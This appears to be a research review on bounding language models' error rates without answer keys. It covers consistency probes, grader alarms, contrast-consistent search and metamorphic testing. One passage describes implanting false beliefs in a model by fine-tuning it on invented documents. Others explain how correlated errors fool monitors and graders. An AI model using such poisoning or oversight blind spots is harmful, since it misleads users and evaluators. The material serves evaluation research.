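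The tester can make this swap in any of the 88 pairs without a contradiction. Each swap adds two wrong answers, so the data are compatible with any even number of wrong answers from 12 to 188 out of 200. Any statistic calculated from the answers alone is the same for all these answer keys, so it cannot help the tester choose between them.

People would doubt that a modern model is wrong about 94% of simple comparisons because of what they already know about such models or about the numbers, not because its answers are consistent. Checking even some of the answers against the key can lower the maximum a great deal. Suppose the tester looks up the correct answers for 50 of the 88 consistent pairs, chosen at random, and finds no flips. If there were four flips among the 88, a sample of 50 would miss all of them only 3% of the time. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that there are at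 most three flips, and so at most 18 wrong answers, which lowers the maximum error rate from 94% to 9%.

Gorbett and colleagues apply the same argument to two models that judge the same claims. They define a *false agreement* as both models accepting the same false claim. The minimum rate, their floor, is the share of pairs in which both models accept both claims. The maximum is the share of pairs with at least one claim that both models accept, since that claim might be the false one.

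Suppose two models each accept both claims in the same 6 of 100 pairs, and accept the same single claim in another 84. Their rate of false agreement is then between 6%, if the shared claim is true in all 84 pairs, and 90%, if it is false in all 84. Bounds like these are *sharp*, meaning that each end is the correct rate under some possible answer key, so nobody can tighten them without further assumptions.

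For someone who relies on the two models, the more useful number is the chance that a claim is false when both accept it. In the example, both models accept the same claim in 90 pairs, and that claim could be false in anywhere from 7% to 100% of them. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the upper end is always 100%.

They also measured how loose the maximum is in practice, using the text answers of up to 15 open-weight models on four data sets. The median maximum was between 71% and 94%, depending on the data set, while the true rate of false agreement was between 2% and 33%.

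### Two error rates that fit the same disagreement

Repeated sampling from one model doesn't remove the ambiguity. For questions with two possible answers, the 20% floor at a disagreement rate of 32% is the smaller solution of 2E(1 − E) = 0.32, where E is the probability of a wrong answer. The larger solution is 80%, because swapping E and 1 − E leaves the product unchanged.

If the error rate varies between questions and the samples disagree 32% of the time, the average error rate can be anywhere from 20% to 80%. For example, it is 50% for a model that is wrong 20% of the time on half of the questions and 80% of the time on the other half. As with complement pairs, more disagreement narrows the range. The average can be anywhere from 0% to 100% when the samples never disagree, but it must be exactly 50% when they disagree half the time.

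With three or more possible answers, the inconsistency rate sets no maximum on the error rate. A model might give one wrong answer 80% of the time and a different wrong answer the other 20%. Two samples from it would disagree 32% of the time, and it would never be right. The inequality for generated programs in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* sets no maximum either, since a model whose programs never disagree can have any error rate.

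### What disagreement between graders rules out

Andrés Corrada-Emmanuel uses this asymmetry to evaluate graders without an answer key. His method, set out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, lists every possible evaluation of a grader and rules out those that conflict with the grades. Each evaluation consists of three numbers, which give how many items deserve each grade and how many of each kind the grader got right.

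Suppose a grader marks ten pieces of work, passing four and failing six. Before anyone sees the grades, there are 286 possible evaluations. One is that seven pieces deserved to pass, and that the grader was right about three of them and about one of the other three pieces. The grades rule this out. If only one of the six fails was right, the other five went to work that deserved to pass, so the grader passed only two of the seven, not three.

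Going through the whole list this way leaves 35 evaluations. That is a large reduction, but they still include one in which every grade is right and one in which every grade is wrong.

If two graders give the same piece of work different grades, at least one of them is wrong. If they agree on every piece, they must be equally accurate, but their accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

The system becomes an alarm when a user sets a standard that every grader must meet. In *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) tried it on language models that had graded 281 answers PaLM 2, a Google model, gave to arithmetic problems. The standard required each grader to correctly grade more than half of the right answers and more than half of the wrong ones.

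Mistral Large marked only 27 answers as incorrect, so it could meet the standard only if at most 53 answers were incorrect, since 27 is not more than half of 54. GPT-4 Turbo marked only 47 answers as correct, so it could meet the standard only if at most 93 were correct. Both graders could therefore meet the standard only if there were at most 146 answers, but there were 281. At least one grader must have missed the standard, whichever answers were actually correct.

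Both graders had in fact fallen short. Mistral Large caught 26 of the 237 incorrect answers, and GPT-4 Turbo recognised 21 of the 44 correct ones. But if GPT-4 Turbo had given the same marks as Mistral Large, the alarm would not have gone off. Those marks would have been perfect under an answer key with 27 incorrect answers, even though both graders would really have missed 211 mistakes. As Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues acknowledge, the alarm can never prove that all the graders are working properly.

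The alarm for three possible grades used 25 comparisons of chatbot replies from MT-Bench, a set of questions for comparing chatbots. The two graders were GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's authors.

| Grader | First reply better | Second reply better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts* reports that requiring any accuracy above 46% on each of the three kinds of comparison would trigger the alarm, and *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* reports an alarm at 50%. Both figures are too low. Suppose the first reply was better in 6 comparisons, the second was better in 15, and 4 were ties. The panel could have judged 5 of the 6, 10 of the 15 and all 4 ties correctly, and GPT-4 could have judged 4 of the 6, all 15 and 3 of the 4 ties correctly. Both would then be at least two-thirds accurate on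 every kind of comparison, so requiring a lower accuracy cannot trigger the alarm.

A standard of more than two thirds does trigger it. The panel and GPT-4 could both meet that standard only if there were at most 5 comparisons of the first kind, 14 of the second and 4 ties, or 23 in total. There were 25, so at least one of them did not meet the standard.

Even with the corrected threshold, the alarm can miss high error rates. An alarm set at 50% would not have gone off, although the panel and GPT-4 were each far below 50% accuracy on one kind of comparison. By the majority vote of human experts, the panel was right about only one of the four comparisons in which the first reply was better, and GPT-4 was right about only one of the seven ties.

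### A search for truth that any rule can satisfy

Some researchers have used consistency to look for correct answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for this, *contrast-consistent search*. It works on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text.

The method turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and one with the answer "No". A small classifier reads the activations for each statement and gives a probability that it is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the classifier to make the following score as low as possible, averaged over many questions:

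(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the classifier from giving 0.5 to everything, which would also be consistent. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, score 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The formula does not use the correct answers. Burns and colleagues relied on the idea that truth has consistency properties that few other features of a model are likely to share.

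Averaged over five models and ten data sets, the method was right 71.2% of the time. When the same models answered directly, they were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for favouring one answer. Classifiers trained with an answer key reached 83.7%.

However, the 71.2% depended partly on the answer key. The formula sorts questions into two groups but doesn't determine which group has the answer "Yes", so Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling was more accurate on each test set. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle determine the right labelling, because "A and B" is true only when both parts are, and reversing every answer would break that relation.

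Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a classifier can get the best possible score by following any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, so the problem goes well beyond a choice between two readings. For example, h could be 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number. If the classifier gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the two probabilities always add up to 1, so the first term of the score is zero. One of them is always 0, so the second term is zero too, even though the classifier's answers depend only on the number of letters.

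The second theorem by Farquhar and colleagues applies to any classifier and any list of desired answers. Wherever the classifier's answer differs from the list, they replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. The classifier then gives every answer on the list, and its score stays the same, provided that the formula treats high and low probabilities symmetrically. The proof by Gorbett and colleagues is similar, but it changes which claims are true instead of changing the classifier's answers.

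The theorems show that such classifiers exist, but not that training would find them. A small classifier that sees only activations may be unable to count letters. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, including one with film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt at random and trained the classifier 50 times from different starting points. Its accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance. In many runs, it had instead learned to perfectly separate prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

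Real data rarely contain anything so odd, so another experiment used prompts that described an expert called Alice and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The classifier learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. With a model trained to follow instructions, the result was equally clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times. These experiments show that other features can satisfy the consistency formula as well as truth does, so when the method finds the truth, it is because truth happens to be the most prominent feature in the activations. They don't show how often the method goes wrong on ordinary text.

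### What the assumption of independent errors buys

Agreement between different models can be much more informative if they make their mistakes independently. If two such models also rarely err, they will seldom be wrong about the same question, so their agreement is good evidence that they are right.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, applied this idea to patient records, where several observers may record different responses and nobody knows the true one. Their method uses the current estimates of the observers' error rates to calculate how likely each possible answer is to be true, then uses those probabilities to estimate the error rates again. It repeats these two steps until the estimates converge.

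For three models and two possible answers, the error rates can be calculated directly. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, start from the fact that two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, models 1 and 2 agree at a rate of

a₁₂ = e₁e₂ + (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)

which can be rearranged as

2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

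Three models form three pairs, so there are three such equations for three unknown error rates. Solving for the first gives

(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

Suppose the first and second models agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 1 − 2e₁ is 0.8 or −0.8, and e₁ is 10% or 90%. The same calculation gives 20% or 80% for the second model and 30% or 70% for the third. Platanios and colleagues assume that every model does better than chance, which leaves 10%, 20% and 30%. Without either assumption, the 26% disagreement between the first two models would show only that their error rates add up to at least 26%.

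The result depends heavily on independence. Suppose now that all three models share a set of misconceptions, which make them all wrong on the same 10% of questions. On the other 90% they make independent errors at the same rates as before. Their agreement rises to 77%, 69% and 66%, and the formula gives these estimates:

| Model | True error rate | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 10% |
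| 2 | 28% | 17% |
| 3 | 37% | 26% |

All three models have become worse, yet the estimated error rates for the second and third have fallen and the estimate for the first has barely changed. The estimates do not look suspicious. In the extreme case, where the models make exactly the same mistakes, they always agree and the formula gives an error rate of zero.

The method can still be accurate in favourable conditions. Platanios and colleagues tested it on NELL, a system that sorted noun phrases into categories, such as deciding whether "Monongahela" is a river. Its classifiers relied on different clues, such as the spelling of a phrase or the verbs that appeared with it. When the researchers assumed that three classifiers erred independently, their estimates of the error rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some fell outside the possible range of 0% to 50%. NELL's designers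 had tried to make the classifiers err independently, but the rate at which two of them erred together differed from the rate expected under independence by, on average, about eight times that expected rate.

Platanios and colleagues then dropped the assumption that errors were strictly independent. With four classifiers, there are 15 unknown rates, one for each classifier and one for each group that might err together, but only 11 agreement rates to calculate them from, so infinitely many solutions fit. The researchers chose the one with the least dependence between errors, and the average mistake fell to 0.5 percentage points. The method also ranked the four classifiers correctly in all 15 categories. It did less well on classifiers that matched brain scans to passages of a novel, with average mistakes of 4.4 points for eight classifiers and 11 points for four.

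These estimates are useful, but choosing the solution with the least dependence assumes something about the errors that nobody has checked. A later version, *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017), combines an assumption with a provable claim. It assumes that classifiers that agree are more likely to be right, which can be false. It also uses the fact that when classifiers violate a sound logical constraint, at least one of them must be wrong.

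Models' errors can also be correlated across all claims even if they are independent on the false ones. Suppose half of all claims are false, and each of three models wrongly accepts 40% of the false claims but never rejects a true one. Each model then has an overall error rate of 20%. If their errors on false claims are independent, any two models are both wrong on 16% of the false claims, or 8% of all claims. Under the formula's independence assumption, this figure would be 20% × 20% = 4%, so the formula gives an error rate of 14% for each model instead of 20%.

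Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues criticise the formula for this reason and solve the equations with separate error rates for each true answer. Their solution still comes in two mirror-image versions, and choosing between them requires outside information. Usefully, it sometimes produces impossible numbers, which prove that the errors were not independent, though errors can also be dependent when the numbers are possible. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) reports a test in which a solution of this kind estimated that 21% of the items belonged to a category that really contained 40%.

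### A maximum that failed on film reviews

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether the method of Dawid and Skene could set a maximum on how often two language models agree on a wrong answer. They used it to estimate each model's error rate from the pattern of agreement among all the models. For each pair, they took the smaller of the two estimates as the maximum, since two models can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong.

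How often two models err together depends on whether their errors are independent. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both will accept 0.5% of them if their errors are independent, but up to 5% if they are not. In tests on classifiers that read the models' activations, Gorbett and colleagues found that errors were positively correlated in at least 89% of the 498 combinations of model pair and data set.

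The true rate of false agreement was higher than the estimated maximum for 51 of 78 pairs of models on film reviews, 39 of 105 pairs on judging whether one sentence followed from another, 33 of 91 pairs on questions about a passage, and 9 of 105 pairs on simple facts. When several models accept the same false claim, the method tends to treat their agreement as evidence that the claim is true, which lowers its estimate of their error rates.

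For the film reviews, the median estimated maximum error rate was 7.9%, but the median proven minimum, calculated from claim pairs in which both models accepted both claims, was 12.0%. So for at least one pair of models, the estimated maximum must have been lower than the proven minimum. A tester could have discovered this failure without an answer key by comparing the two numbers.

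## Which errors a fixed probe set can expose

The *gap* is the true error rate minus the error floor. The model with 12 contradictions and 5 flips among 100 complement pairs had a gap of five percentage points (11% minus 6%).

That whole gap came from *consistent errors*, wrong answers that are not part of any violation. With other kinds of probe, the gap can also include wrong answers that are part of a violation. Suppose the right answer to a question is the Rhine, and a model given five wordings of the question answers "the Loire" three times and "the Rhône" twice. All five answers are wrong, but the largest-group rule proves only two errors.

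### When two wrong answers match

A probe exposes an error only if it links the wrong answer to another answer that isn't wrong in a matching way. *Metamorphic Coverage* (Ba, Jiang and Rigger, 2025) illustrates this with a short program that should return the difference between two numbers. If the first number is larger, the program subtracts correctly. Otherwise it runs a second line, which adds 1 by mistake. For 2 and 3, it returns 2 instead of 1.

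The order of the numbers shouldn't affect the answer, so a tester can swap them. For 3 and 2, the program uses the correct line and returns 1, which contradicts the earlier answer. Adding 10 to both numbers shouldn't affect the answer either, but 12 and 13 go through the same faulty line as 2 and 3, and the program returns 2 again. The program passes this test however many pairs the tester shifts. Swapping also misses the fault when the two numbers are equal. For 5 and 5, the program returns 1 instead of 0, and swapping them produces the same input.

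Ba and colleagues looked at 64 known bugs in database engines, compilers and constraint solvers. For 50 of them, the fix changed code that ran for only one of the two linked inputs. For the other 14, the program ran the faulty function on both inputs but reached it from different places. Testers had already found all 64 bugs by comparing outputs, so these figures don't show how many bugs such comparisons miss.

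These comparisons may check only a small part of a program. In the same study, 100 pairs of tests ran about 22% of the lines of code in the database engine SQLite. Only 1–3% of the lines ran for one member of a pair and not for the other.

A language model has no comparable lines of code, but the same principle applies. If two linked questions draw on the same mistaken belief, the answers will probably agree.

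### Where errors stay hidden

A fixed probe set cannot expose a wrong answer to a question that is not in any of its probes. A tester can add a probe for almost any question by pairing it with a reworded version, but the probe will expose an error only if the model answers the two versions differently.

Models repeat many of their errors when a question is reworded. For example, a model that has learned the wrong year for a battle will tend to give that year however the tester asks. Cho and colleagues found that in about 27% of their tests, the relation held even though the model's answer to the original input was wrong. Larger models do not necessarily have fewer errors of this kind. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that as models grow, errors that a model repeats in every sample stay as common or become more common, while errors that vary between samples become much rarer.

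False beliefs can also support each other, so that a model's wrong answers to different questions agree. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced such beliefs by training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that treated a false claim as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

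The researchers then gave the model tasks that depended on the claim without stating it. They had it write code for a smart oven, asked it about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and had it estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. For all but the most blatant of 24 false claims, the trained models' answers to such questions mostly fitted the false version. A tester who checked the recipe against the safety rules might therefore find no contradiction.

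These beliefs may be better connected than ordinary misconceptions, because the documents described a whole world in which the claim was true, with reasons and consequences. When Slocum and colleagues instead edited individual facts inside the model, they often changed one consequence of a claim but not the others. Consistency probes are more likely to catch errors of that kind. Models trained on blatant falsehoods also contradicted themselves. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could recognise it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text. A probe that compared the model's answers on those two tasks would expose the error.

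### Single errors that cause no violation

Even one wrong answer among correct ones can go undetected, depending on the relation between the questions. For example, the correct answers to "Is the Rhine longer than 1,000 km?" and "Is the Rhine longer than 500 km?" are both yes, and a yes to the first implies a yes to the second. A model that wrongly says no only to the second contradicts itself, but if it wrongly says no only to the first, there is no violation, because both answers would be correct for a river of 700 km.

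Transitivity checks have a similar weakness. Suppose a tester asks whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine, the Rhine longer than the Loire, and the Loire longer than the Danube. The correct answers are yes, yes and no. If a model gets only the third question wrong, it answers yes to all three, which is impossible. But if it gets only the first wrong, its answers fit a possible order, from longest to shortest, of Rhine, Danube, Loire, so the check misses the error.

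| Relation | Single wrong answers that cause a violation |
|---|---|
| Two wordings of a question | 2 of 2 |
| Complement pair | 2 of 2 |
| Implication between two true claims or two false ones | 1 of 2 |
| Implication from a false claim to a true one | 0 of 2 |
| Three comparisons in a circle | 1 of 3 |

More comparisons don't solve the problem. If a model ranks 50 rivers by length but swaps two neighbours, its answers still fit a single order, so they pass every transitivity probe. Such swaps seem to be the most likely mistakes, because neighbours are the rivers closest in length. To expose the swap, the tester needs another kind of question, such as how long each river is in kilometres, and even that won't work if the model's lengths put the two rivers in the same wrong order.

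### The largest floor a probe set can yield

Each probe set limits how high the floor can be. The floor is the distance from the model's answers to the nearest consistent set of answers, so it cannot exceed the largest such distance over all possible answers. Coding theorists call this maximum the covering radius.

A violated complement pair proves just one error in two answers, so the floor for complement pairs can never exceed 50%.

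Comparisons have the same limit, however many there are. Reversing every answer in a consistent ranking gives the opposite ranking, which is also consistent. Whatever the model answers, it agrees with one of these two rankings on at least half of the questions, so the nearest consistent set of answers differs from the model's on at most half.

For m wordings of a question with r possible answers, the limit follows from the largest-group rule. The smallest possible value for the largest group comes from spreading the answers as evenly as possible among the r options. At least one option must still receive m/r answers, rounded up, so

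largest possible floor = m − ⌈m/r⌉ wrong answers

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. With five wordings and four options, 5/4 rounds up to 2, so the tester can prove at most three errors in five answers, or 60%.

| Wordings | Two options | Four options | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| 10 | 50% | 70% | 90% |

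Adding another wording can lower the limit. If a question has four options, the answers to four wordings can all differ, but a fifth answer must repeat one of them, and the repeated answer might be correct.

Real answers rarely reach the limit. For example, a model that picks one of four options at random is wrong 75% of the time. If it answers five wordings of each question, the largest group of matching answers averages about 2.5, so the lower bound on its error rate averages about 50%.

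If the probes cover only part of a test, the limit shrinks in proportion. Suppose a tester wants a floor for 1,000 answers, but only 300 of them belong to complement pairs. Those 150 pairs can prove at most 150 errors, which is 15% of the total:

0.30 × 50% = 15%

With five wordings and four options, the same coverage gives a limit of 18%. Partial coverage also lowers the bound computed from observed contradictions. If 12% of the 150 pairs are contradictory, at least 18 answers are wrong. That is 6% of the 300 covered answers but only 1.8% of all 1,000, because the other 700 could all be right.

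This scaling isn't necessary if the tester chose the covered questions at random, because they are then a sample of the whole test and a confidence interval can extend the lower bound to the rest. But in practice, testers tend to cover the questions for which relations are easy to write, and those may be easier or harder to answer than the others.

A floor of 5% therefore looks different once we know that the probe set could never have given more than 15%.

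### One misconception, a thousand violations

Suppose a model says that cakes bake at 450°F when asked in Fahrenheit, but at 175°C, which is about 350°F, when asked in Celsius. A tester asks for the temperature in both units for 1,000 cake recipes and finds 1,000 violations. No two of these probes share an answer, so at least 1,000 of the model's 2,000 answers are wrong, and its error rate on these questions is at least 50%.

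But the probes have exposed only one misconception. Another thousand recipes would add a thousand wrong answers without revealing anything new about the model, while ten probes on unrelated subjects might reveal ten different misconceptions. Correcting the one belief would remove every violation without improving the model at anything else.

Software testers know this problem from *fuzzing*, in which they feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a tool on more than 300,000 crashing inputs from 14 programs. These inputs came from only 50 bugs, an average of about 6,000 per bug.

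*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) reviewed 32 papers on fuzzing and found that many counted "unique crashes" instead of bugs, using automatic rules to discard duplicates. In its experiments, these rules greatly overcounted bugs. They could also hide some bugs by grouping crashes that had different causes.

Herter and colleagues group crashes by using a language model to turn each crash's technical record into a list of numbers, then clustering similar lists. If several groupings are good, their tool chooses the one with the fewest groups. They reason that if two bugs end up in one group and a developer fixes only one, the other will probably turn up in the next round of testing.

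The cause of a contradiction between two answers is not recorded, so the tester has to use judgement to group violations by subject or apparent mistake. The number of distinct misconceptions is therefore less certain than the number of wrong answers.

### How many relations can replace an answer key

Adding different kinds of relation is one way to find more distinct errors. In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014) measured how much this helps in ordinary software. They used a tool to make 4,733 altered copies, each with one planted fault, of five Java programs of 153 to 929 lines.

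Computer science students with no experience of metamorphic testing wrote the relations. They received three hours of training, then worked alone for 90 minutes on each program. After the researchers removed invalid relations and duplicates, 99 remained.

They compared these relations with two other ways of testing. The weaker one detected a fault only if the program crashed. The stronger one compared each output with that of the original program, which served as a true oracle. Each method could use up to 1,000 test inputs per program. On the researchers' scale, 0% means the relations caught no more faults than checking for crashes, and 100% means they caught as many as the oracle.

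| Program's task | Relations | Average number needed to reach 90% | Score with all relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding nearest neighbours | 16 | 5 | 96% |
| Simplifying a finite automaton | 16 | 4 | 103% |
| Packing several knapsacks | 27 | 4 | 102% |
| Multiplying sparse matrices | 22 | 3 | 118% |
| Covering a set | 18 | 6 | 100% |

Scores above 100% were possible because the relations generated some inputs that the oracle test didn't use.

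Of the 99 relations, 19 reached 90% on their own, while 14 scored below 10%. To study the effect of variety, Liu and colleagues asked four people to sort the relations into groups of similar ones. Relations picked from different groups caught more faults on average than the same number picked at random, though the improvement wasn't statistically significant for two of the five programs. The results also varied less from one selection to another for all five programs.

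Similar relations add little, as the matrix program shows. Before the researchers planted any faults, the students' relations had exposed three real ones across the programs. In the matrix program, 17 of the 22 relations exposed the same incorrect line, so once a tester had used any of the 17, the other 16 could add nothing about that fault.

These results are encouraging, but they don't mean that six relations can replace an answer key when testing a language model. The study counted a fault as caught if it caused at least one violation in about 1,000 tests. It didn't measure what share of the wrong outputs the relations exposed, which determines the gap. A program with one altered line is also likely to give wrong outputs that conflict with its correct ones, whereas a language model may have learned a misconception along with everything that follows from it.

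The paper's intuitive explanation for why a few relations are enough is that two different polynomials can agree at only a limited number of points, so checking a few values will usually tell them apart. However, that check requires the correct values. A relation only compares outputs with each other, so the linearity test can't catch a program that computes the wrong linear function.

### More programs or more test inputs

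A tester can spend money on getting more answers from a model or on checking the existing answers more thoroughly. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* compares the two options for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the MBPP exercises and HumanEval, another set of Python exercises. The detection rate is the share of tasks with a known error on which the model's programs disagreed at least once.

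| Programs per task | Test inputs per task | Detection rate, MBPP | Detection rate, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 40% | 33% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 72% | 70% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 81% | 82% |
| 10 | 100 | 68% | 66% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 74% | 72% |

On MBPP, using a hundred times as many test inputs raised detection by only six percentage points, while going from two programs to ten raised it by 32. Extra inputs can only reveal differences between the programs, and 100 inputs were apparently enough to reveal most of them. If all ten programs contain the same mistake, no input will make them disagree.

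Sampling more programs helps when the model doesn't always write the same one. Suppose it writes one version of a program 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Two samples will include both versions 18% of the time, ten samples 65% of the time, and fifty samples more than 99% of the time. But if the model writes the same wrong program every time, fifty samples are no more likely to expose the error than two.

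This helps explain why adding more programs brings smaller gains. Going from 10 to 50 programs raised the detection rate on MBPP by only nine percentage points, while the cost rose from about $9 to $44. Even with 50 programs, the test missed 19% of the tasks with errors.

Valentin and colleagues also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. With ten programs per task, raising it from 0.2 to 1 increased detection on MBPP from 54% to 81%, at almost no extra cost. However, a lower bound measured at a temperature of 1 may not hold for someone who uses the model at 0.2.

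A high detection rate doesn't imply a high lower bound on the error rate, either. If one program out of fifty disagrees with the rest, the model has made at least one error on the task. If the other 49 are all wrong in the same way, the true error rate is at least 98%, but the disagreement proves only that it is at least 2%.

### Estimating what remains undiscovered

A fixed list of probes eventually stops exposing new errors. If the tester can draw fresh probes at random from a larger pool, they can use the errors found so far to roughly estimate how many new ones to expect.

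The mathematician I. J. Good published the usual method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. It uses the number of distinct errors that have appeared exactly once. If 12 errors appeared exactly once in 1,000 random probes, the chance that the next probe will reveal a new error is about

12 / 1,000 = 1.2%

To see why, imagine setting aside one of the 1,000 probes at random. Its error would be new to someone who had seen only the other 999 if it is one of the 12 that appeared once. The chance of picking such a probe is 12 in 1,000, and the next probe is in nearly the same position as the one set aside. (This assumes that each probe reveals at most one distinct error.)

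Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the method to reports from prerelease software testers. They checked it on simulated programs with known bugs. With 20 equally common bugs and 50 reports, the estimated chance of encountering a new bug averaged 8.1%, and the true chance 7.7%.

They call the estimate an upper bound because it is never too low on average, but a single estimate can still be too low. In the same simulation, the estimate equalled or exceeded the true chance in only 57% of samples, so a tester who needs a safe limit has to add a margin.

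*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a margin that holds for any distribution of errors. With N independent probes, the estimate is within

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

of the true chance, with a probability of at least 1 − γ. For 1,000 probes and 95% confidence, this margin is about 16 percentage points. The tester in the example could therefore guarantee only that the chance of a new error is below about 17%. A margin of one point would take roughly 257,000 probes. The estimate is often much closer than this, as in the simulation, but the guarantee has to allow for the worst case.

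The calculation also depends on how the tester groups errors. If each of the 1,000 cake recipes counts as a separate error, every error has appeared exactly once, and the estimated chance of a new one is 100%. If they all count as one misconception, the estimate is zero. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes the same effect when a program fails to recognise paraphrases as the same item. The program counts too many items as appearing only once, so the estimate is too high.

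*Capture–recapture* methods, which ecologists use to count animals, estimate the number of undiscovered errors rather than the chance of encountering one. Suppose one set of random probes reveals 40 distinct errors and a second, independent set reveals 30, with 20 errors in both. The second set found half of the first set's errors. If it also found half of all errors, its 30 errors are half of a total of 60. The two sets together found 50, so about 10 remain undiscovered.

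This calculation assumes that the second set is no more likely to find errors the first set found than errors it missed. If some errors are easier to expose than others, both sets will tend to find the easier ones, so the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low.

The Chao1 estimator, which *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* also uses, needs only one set of probes. It estimates the number of undiscovered errors as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of errors that have appeared once and f₂ is the number that have appeared twice. If 12 errors have appeared once and 6 have appeared twice, the estimate is 144/12 = 12 undiscovered errors. Statisticians usually treat this as an estimate of the minimum, because many very rare errors might not appear in the sample at all.

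The number of errors and the chance of meeting one can lead to different decisions. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that ten bugs in an obscure menu affect fewer people than one bug on the sign-in screen. They also stress that the estimated chance depends on where the sample came from. The 1.2% applies to the next probe from the tester's own pool, and would apply to a user's next question only if users' questions were like the probes in that pool.

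None of these methods can account for errors that the probes cannot expose. Such an error has no chance of appearing in any draw, so it adds nothing to the number of errors seen once or to the overlap between two sets. Ba and colleagues' faulty subtraction program is an extreme case. It is wrong whenever the first number isn't the larger one, but a tester who only added the same number to both inputs could run a million random probes without a violation and would estimate the chance of finding a new error as zero.

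## How much error the minimum misses in measured systems

Researchers can measure the gap only on questions with an answer key. Several groups have run label-free checks on such questions, then used the key to see how much error the checks missed.

### Programs that agree and are wrong

*Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* provides the most direct measurement because it records disagreement and error for the same programs on the same inputs. Sixteen models, the newest from 2025, wrote ten programs for each of 426 MBPP exercises and 164 HumanEval exercises. The researchers ran the programs on 1,000 inputs per exercise and compared the outputs with each other and with those of a reference program.

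On MBPP, two programs by the same model gave different outputs 12.0% of the time on average. Halving this gives a minimum error rate of 6.0%, but the true error rate was 30.1%. On HumanEval, the programs disagreed 5.6% of the time, which gives a minimum of 2.8%, and the true error rate was 10.5%. The minimum therefore accounted for about a fifth of the error on MBPP and a little over a quarter on HumanEval. Leaving out the comparisons of a program with itself would raise the MBPP minimum only slightly, to about 6.7%.

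Part of the gap may come from vague exercises, like the one on which Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs all agreed but failed the tests. Richter and Papadakis listed 12 exercises with faulty descriptions. These would explain at most about three of the 24 percentage points, but there may be other faulty exercises.

The average also hides large differences between models. The extended version of the paper by Valentin and colleagues gives figures for each one, including these for HumanEval:

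| Model | Error rate | Disagreement | Floor | Exercises with errors that showed a disagreement | Error rate where programs never disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 21.4% | 19.5% | 9.8% | 92% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 4.8% | 2.4% | 70% | 4.6% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 6.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 30% | 6.0% |

The minimum accounted for almost half of LLaMA's error but only about a twentieth of Claude's. Judged by disagreement alone, Claude looks 29 times better than LLaMA, but its error rate was a little under a third of LLaMA's. As the last column shows, LLaMA's programs were much more likely than usual to be right when all ten agreed, while Claude's error rate when its programs agreed was almost the same as its overall rate.

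On average across the 16 models, the check found a disagreement in 69% of the exercises with an error in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. These shares are much higher than the fifth or quarter of the error that the floor accounts for, because a single disagreement is enough to flag an exercise.

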